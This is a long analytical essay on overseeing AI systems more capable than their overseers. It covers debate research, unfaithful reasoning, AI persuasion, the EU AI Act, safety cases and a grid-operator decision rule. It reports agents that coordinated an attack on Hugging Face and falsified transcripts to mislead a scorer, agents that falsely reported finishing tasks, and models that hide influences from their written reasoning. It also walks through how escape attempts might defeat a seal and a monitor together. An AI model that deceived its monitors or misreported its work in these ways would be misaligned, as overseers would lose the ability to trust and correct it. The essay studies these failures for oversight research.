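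A style that suits a small verifier can also suit people, but the same training can teach a system with a different aim to mislead them. The small verifier coped better with the sneaky solutions than the human readers did, perhaps because only the verifier had practised on them. Both this method and Kim and Lee's later version depend on problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that others would find methods that need few known answers or none.

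### Accepting wrong advice along with right

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without improving their judgment. Suppose a reader accepts 60 percent of a system's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 80 and 60 percent. If half the system's answers are right, her accuracy stays at 60 percent. If 90 percent are right, her accuracy rises from 60 to 76 percent, although she has only become more trusting. Better judgment would widen the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is still 20 points.

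Gagan Bansal and colleagues found much the same pattern in "Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?" (2021). They asked people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

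Explanations do not always have this effect. In "Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system highlighted its route, because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. On easy mazes, the highlighting made little difference. This fits Elasky and colleagues' observation that AI judges benefited from criticism when they checked it.

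Conversation can also help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could question an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. To beat the assistant, they must have caught some of its mistakes. But it was a 2022 language model that nobody had trained to win arguments, so its mistakes were probably easier to catch than a current system's.

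### Hints that models do not mention

Careful checking can also fail if an explanation leaves out what decided the answer. Modern language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and several teams have tested whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early method in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the model gives the same answer after researchers break a crucial step, that step probably had little effect on the answer.

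Anthropic used a simpler test in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader could have examined every step of an argument about biology or law without learning about the hint.

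*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful explanations without planting any hints. A model might say yes when asked whether one thing is larger than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and justify each answer differently. At least one of the justifications must be a rationalisation. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

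These tests may exaggerate the problem for difficult work. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it usually can't carry out a long calculation that way, so the steps it writes for a hard problem are more likely to be ones it needed. The models in Anthropic's test are now old, and newer ones don't necessarily reveal more of their reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

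### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The most worrying evidence is about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June and since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

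Much of this advantage came from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached for eight more hours. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

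The people who read these claims could hardly tell which were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A hospital or court would therefore learn little about whether an AI system's explanation was true by asking people whether it had been informative.

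Some limits of the study make it less alarming. The proposals were matters of opinion, so changing one's mind was not a mistake. Nobody argued the other side, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. The effect of the AI conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a person questioning a single AI adviser is in much the same position as these participants, and many decisions take effect in less than five months.

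A forum could impose a word limit, as both Carro's team and the DeepMind researchers did. This would reduce the advantage of length, but it would also prevent a system from explaining anything that needs more words. The DeepMind researchers saw this as a drawback for critiques of mathematics problems.

### Without an answer key

Nearly all these studies create the gap between system and judge artificially so that researchers can score the result. Some hide a text from the judge, while others use a small model as judge or ask people about subjects they don't know. Kenton and colleagues criticized earlier debate research for this, because it had handicapped human judges by withholding information. But their substitute, a weak model judging a strong one, still needs problems with known answers. In the cases that matter most for answerability, the system has surpassed everyone who might have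 supplied those answers.

The comparison with consultancy is also weak because the consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend, unlike a real adviser. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that consultancy is an especially weak method to compare debate with, and that judges' accuracy is the wrong measure for safety. It would be more useful to know whether a method gives a system more reason to tell the truth than to deceive. A judge can be right quite often even if the system would gain from lying on the questions where she is easiest to fool.

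The percentages will not carry over to questions that nobody can answer. Khan's judges reached 88 percent with debaters who could read and quote from a text that settled the question, and these questions have no such text. Elasky's condition for success is also hard to apply, because only an answer key can show whether a critic is better than the judge. An overseer could measure this on similar problems that people have solved and assume that the result still holds, but that means relying on a track record, which has the same problems as any other when cases change. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other forms of oversight, and Elasky and colleagues report that all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best at a given difference in ability.

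The failures are more likely than the successes to carry over to cases where nobody can check the answer. People who can't separate true claims from false ones when fact-checkers can are unlikely to do so when nobody can. Judges who give in to a strong adviser or favour the longer argument will probably still do so, as will models that leave out what influenced them, because these failures don't depend on anyone knowing the answer. Some failures can also serve as warnings. An overseer who doesn't know who was right can still notice that a critic wins almost every debate, which probably means the critic is exploiting the judge.

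People and AI judges benefit when an explanation or a critic points to something they can check for themselves, such as a highlighted route or an input that breaks a program. This benefit should also carry over to unsolved problems, because the reason for it is clear and applies equally to them. But it is limited to the parts of a problem that contain something judges can check, and according to the theory of debate, some arguments have a flaw that nobody can locate.

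### What would show that an explanation informs

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes testing whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. It would be hard for a system to pass this test by persuasion, because the scientists work without it and being convinced doesn't help them predict an observation. Chess is the field that has come closest to passing. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar test with ordinary people, who had to learn a strategy for choosing informative examples while working on electrical circuits and then use it in two related fields. Some studied alone, some had explanations from a language model, and some had short explanations written by an expert. The language model's explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy.

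The test cases should match the explanation's purpose. A biologist who has learned why a protein folds as it does should be able to predict the shape of a variant nobody has measured. The cleaner needs to know how the city's model scores her, so she should be able to predict how her score would change if her relatives had never lent her money. The city can check her prediction by running the model. An explanation that gave good grounds for the refusal but left out the loans would fail this test, even though it would pass one about evictions.

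Researchers could run such a test on an unanswered question. The system would explain a conclusion to one group of people and the opposite conclusion, just as carefully, to another. A third group would spend the same time studying the problem alone. All three would then predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. If the explanations inform people, those who heard the true side should predict better than those who studied alone, and those who heard the false side should have been harder to convince. The researchers could confirm this only after the experiments. But if the first two groups came away equally convinced of opposite conclusions, the researchers would know immediately that finding an explanation convincing was no evidence that it was true.

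## What oversight can require of systems more capable than their overseers

Lawmakers and companies have to set rules before researchers know which explanations make people better judges, so they don't require anyone to fully understand a system's reasoning. They may instead require, for example, a person who can stop the system or a written argument that it is safe enough. But somebody has to judge whether that person or argument is adequate, and the judge may be less capable than the system.

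### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, public benefits and electricity supply. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

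An overseer can do most of this without understanding the reasons for any particular output. Suppose the city that refused the cleaner an emergency payment is in the EU. The official who oversees its model can learn from past cases where it tends to go wrong, and notice if it suddenly turns down twice as many tenants. She can stop it without knowing what it was about to do. Overriding a single score is harder. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand when to intervene and have the power to do so. The official has the power, but like Herbert with April's application, she can't tell when a particular score is wrong. She could satisfy Article 14 on paper and still have no good way of choosing which refusals to reverse.

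Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of individual outputs from oversight of a system over time. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report while a developer checks months of reports for a decline in accuracy. This check relies on the program's track record, so it protects future patients but comes too late for anyone whose scan the program has already misread.

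Article 86 lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city might tell the cleaner that the model ranked her, that her score fell below the cutoff and that an official followed the ranking. If that explanation is enough, the city can comply without anyone knowing that loans from her relatives counted against her.

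The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted a similar right in data-protection law more strictly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that providing a formula would not be enough, but suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. By that standard, the city should tell the cleaner about the loans but need not explain why it counts them. If nobody could work out which items had mattered, the city would have to either explain less than the court expects or stop using the model.

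Neither provision will help her soon. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same classification of systems, so people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

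By then, more of these systems may be agents, which pursue a goal through many actions over a long period. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. In one of the paper's examples, Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An overseer who approved every transaction could have prevented this, but the newspaper would then have had little reason to use an agent.

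### Setting the terms in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Its main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students. She would object to this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't detect it from any single refusal.

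Before the agent starts, she therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda, perhaps by giving requests for supervision more weight. She repeats this for as long as she uses the agent.

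Oversight of a more capable agent works only under three conditions. The overseer must be able to express her agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another, since a flat list of rules would miss too much. She must be able to check the agent's actions against that agenda, so a million correct justifications would be useless if no human could get through them. Her revisions to the agenda must also take effect reliably and soon.

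The agenda gives people who are answerable in Kiener's strict sense a basis for their answers. The group leader has to defend the agenda and the way she checked the agent against it, but she doesn't have to know why the agent declined a particular student. If both were reasonable and a student still suffered, she owes the student an answer but deserves no blame. If she never looked at the record, she may deserve blame too. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the agent's provider must answer, possibly alongside her.

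This is persuasive for the research group because its head knows better than the agent what she owes her students. A much more capable system might respect every term of an agenda and still do harm in a way its author had never imagined, and she could read the whole record without noticing the harm. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspections can turn into theatre, and claim only that their conditions make this easier to recognise. Their account also leaves out cases in which the supervisor is an institution rather than one person, so a city would still have to decide which official answers for the agenda.

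The most demanding conclusion Baum and colleagues reach is that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet meet the conditions, people should not deploy them until they can. They think present agents probably fall short, and cite a study in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They leave open whether deploying an agent that falls short would also break Article 14.

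### Understanding that fits the job

Someone who inspects an agent's record needs to understand some parts of its work and can leave others to colleagues. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) say designers should decide at the start who has to understand what, and for what purpose. They argue that accountability requires understanding suited to a person's responsibility, access to the evidence, and the authority to act on it.

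In one hypothetical case, an AI system investigates why an energy-storage material wears out. Automated tests have already shown that the material performs acceptably within certain operating limits, but two theories of the wear fit the temperature and charging records equally well. The operators need to know the limits and recognise a reading that calls for a specialist. The scientists need to know why the records don't show which theory is right and what experiment would. Operation can continue while they find out. If a later reading contradicts something the limits depend on, the head of operations has to check whether the limits still hold.

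Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of whether an output passed its checks and who has shown that they understand it. Otherwise an organisation can easily treat its approval of a result as proof that someone understands it. At every handover, they would also require the new team to show that it can find the right expert, explain what the results cover and name the unresolved questions, since receiving the files doesn't show that it can.

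Their cases are hypothetical, and they judged their own designs without measuring what anyone learned. An organisation could also misuse the idea by dividing responsibilities until each is very small. Every operator might then know the limits for one machine, but nobody would be responsible for knowing the reasons for those limits. Zhu and colleagues partly answer this by holding that an organisation can remain responsible for something it doesn't understand if it had a duty to find out. In the cleaner's city, somebody would need to be specifically responsible for understanding and defending the criteria.

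### Safety cases, evaluators and auditors

For the most capable systems, developers may have to argue that the whole system is safe enough, whatever it decides in a particular case. A safety case is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Reviewers then have to understand the safety case, which can be much simpler than the system's own reasoning.

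Suppose a developer wants to train an agent in a sealed environment. In tests, the seal stops 99 percent of escape attempts and a monitoring program detects 90 percent. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. A reviewer can challenge that figure without following the agent's reasoning, by questioning whether the failures are independent. An attempt clever enough to get through the seal may also be clever enough to fool the monitor. If that is always true, the figure rises to one in 100.

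In September 2026 OpenAI turned to safety cases for frontier training, having moved in this direction since the summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also says it required an alignment evaluation before its Astra model could be used more widely inside the company.

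Developers have mostly judged such evidence themselves. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, an internal group at OpenAI evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee, while Google DeepMind relied on its own councils. Their members know the systems well and can see confidential evidence, so they are probably the most competent reviewers available. But they work for the company that wants to proceed, and outsiders have little reason to trust their verdict if nobody else can check it.

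Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a partial remedy on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier": evaluators from outside organisations would work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could come to know a system almost as well as its developers do, and they could see how a company makes decisions in addition to what it publishes. However, they would depend on the company for access. Both pledges are voluntary, so either company could restrict that access if an evaluator's findings became inconvenient.

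In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and kept the results without any superhuman ability, but judging whether those were the right tests takes the same scarce expertise as judging a safety case. Developers also replace models within months, so a model could be deployed and retired between two audits.

### Reading 70,000 messages

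Investigators can also reconstruct an AI system's reasons after something goes wrong. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tried to establish what the agents had been thinking.

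The investigators had two main sources. One was a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had left on a message board they were never supposed to have. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. The investigators could therefore compare what agents told one another with what they wrote for themselves, which historians can seldom do with human conspirators.

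The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and what was missing. At a minute per message, one person would need about 146 working days to read just the message board, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An AI classifier that sorted the messages distinguished two categories so poorly that the investigators merged them.

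No amount of computing would have prevented some of the mistakes. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also could not always tell what a passage of reasoning meant, although the agents wrote in something close to English. Sampling reduced how much they had to read but left wide margins of error. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had taken on work that originated with one coordinating agent, which is compatible with a true share of about 15 to 50 percent.

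The records were not entirely trustworthy. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were false in places, because agents had found a way to disguise some of what they did. All the falsification they saw was small. The agents had a motive to mislead because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. A small part of the agents' communication was also missing from the data. The investigators never found out why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

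METR still concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored, more than to steal the answers. That is a reasonable inference from so many messages and private notes, but it is uncertain because written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision, even when nobody has tampered with it.

Readers of the report have to trust the investigators in turn. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the arrangement, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.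 A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

Even with that access, investigators would need time to examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

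### One change to a power grid

An organisation that has to act on an AI system's advice could combine these substitutes in a graded rule:

1. If people have verified the advice against a standard they accept, act on it.
2. If they can't verify it, but can keep a reliable record and undo the effects, try it on a small scale.
3. Otherwise, withhold action or delay it until the advice meets one of the first two conditions.

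Suppose an AI system that plans better than any engineer proposes changes to a regional power grid. The operator would switch off a direct line from a wind farm to a city on windy evenings, install new settings in 40,000 household batteries, and dismantle the line in spring. The system presents these changes as a single plan, but the operator can judge each one separately.

Switching off a power line can increase the power a grid delivers, even though it looks like a mistake. Suppose a wind farm can supply 300 megawatts to a city through a direct line and one other route. Power divides between the two, and less of it takes the route with more reactance, or opposition to alternating current. If the other route has twice the reactance of the direct line, the direct line carries two thirds of the power. It can safely carry only 150 megawatts, so the two routes together can deliver no more than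 225. With the direct line off, all 300 megawatts take the other route. That route has two circuits side by side, each able to carry 320 megawatts alone, so the city keeps its supply if one fails.

Engineers can use ordinary simulation software to verify a plan to switch off a power line. The software tests whether lines and voltages stay within their limits after the loss of any single component. In a network with thousands of lines, engineers might approve a plan based on this test without understanding why it works. They would also have to confirm that the software's map of the network is up to date, because an outdated map could make the results wrong. If the plan passes, the operator can switch off the line under the conditions the engineers tested.

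Suppose an AI system predicts that new battery settings will keep a power grid's frequency steadier, but nobody can check this by simulation because there is no good model of how thousands of batteries from different makers react together. The operator could start with 400 of the 40,000 batteries, keep the old settings ready and decide beforehand what change in frequency will restore them automatically. If each battery supplies 5 kilowatts, the failure of all 400 would remove 2 megawatts from the grid, compared with 200 megawatts for all 40,000. The trial has to start small because restoring the old settings takes seconds but doesn't undo a blackout. A trial this small could miss trouble that appears only when many batteries respond to one another, so the operator would have to expand it in steps. The operator should also keep the trial's log where the AI system can't alter it.

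The case for dismantling the line rests on a thirty-year forecast that no engineer can follow and nobody can check now. Rebuilding the line would take years. The operator should leave it standing, pay for the maintenance and reconsider the decision next year.

Somebody can answer for each of these choices. The engineer can show which failures she simulated, the trial manager can say why he chose 400 batteries and who could stop the trial, and the board can explain why it kept the line. None of them has to explain how the system arrived at the plan. If the system counts as a safety component of the grid, Article 14 will require human oversight of it, but residents will have no right to an explanation under Article 86 because that article excludes critical infrastructure.

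### The cost of waiting

If the engineers had refused to switch off the line until they understood how the system found the idea, their caution would have wasted at least 75 megawatts of wind power. Over seven windy evenings of five hours each, that is 2,625 megawatt-hours.

For advice that nobody can verify, the operator can at least set out what a delay would have to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that the change causes a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *d* the chance that waiting would expose the problem. If each week costs *c*, waiting *w* weeks is worthwhile on average when

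*d* × *p* × *L* > *c* × *w*

With a loss of $500 million, a 1 percent chance of disaster (*p*) and an even chance of discovering the problem in time (*d*), the left side is $2.5 million. If delay costs $100,000 a week, the operator should be willing to wait up to 25 weeks. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1 percent, it should wait no more than 2.5 weeks. But *p* is the number people are least likely to know when they can't follow the reasons for the change. The formula is more useful for showing when a delay is pointless, because *d* is zero if nobody is using the time to look for problems.

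The rule's drawbacks may also grow as systems improve, because the best ideas of a very capable system could be ones that people can neither check nor try on a small scale. Those ideas would go unused, and pressure to relax the rule would grow each time one later turned out to be right.

A grid operator usually has no competitor in its region, but AI developers do, so they can object that rivals will not wait. If a careful company pauses while a careless one continues, the world still gets the careless company's system, and the careful company loses its influence over what happens next. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and after the Hugging Face attack it paused some training for two weeks. It also kept a significant number of other training and evaluation jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. A leading developer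 can therefore wait for weeks after a serious incident, but this is little evidence of whether it would wait for a year with a rival close behind.

The objection also depends on the company's own system being safer than its rival's. A company that can neither verify what its system does nor reverse the effects has little evidence for that. It has a stronger case for a law that makes everyone wait, since its rivals would then bear the same burden. The EU has such a law for high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed the first requirements for those systems by sixteen months.
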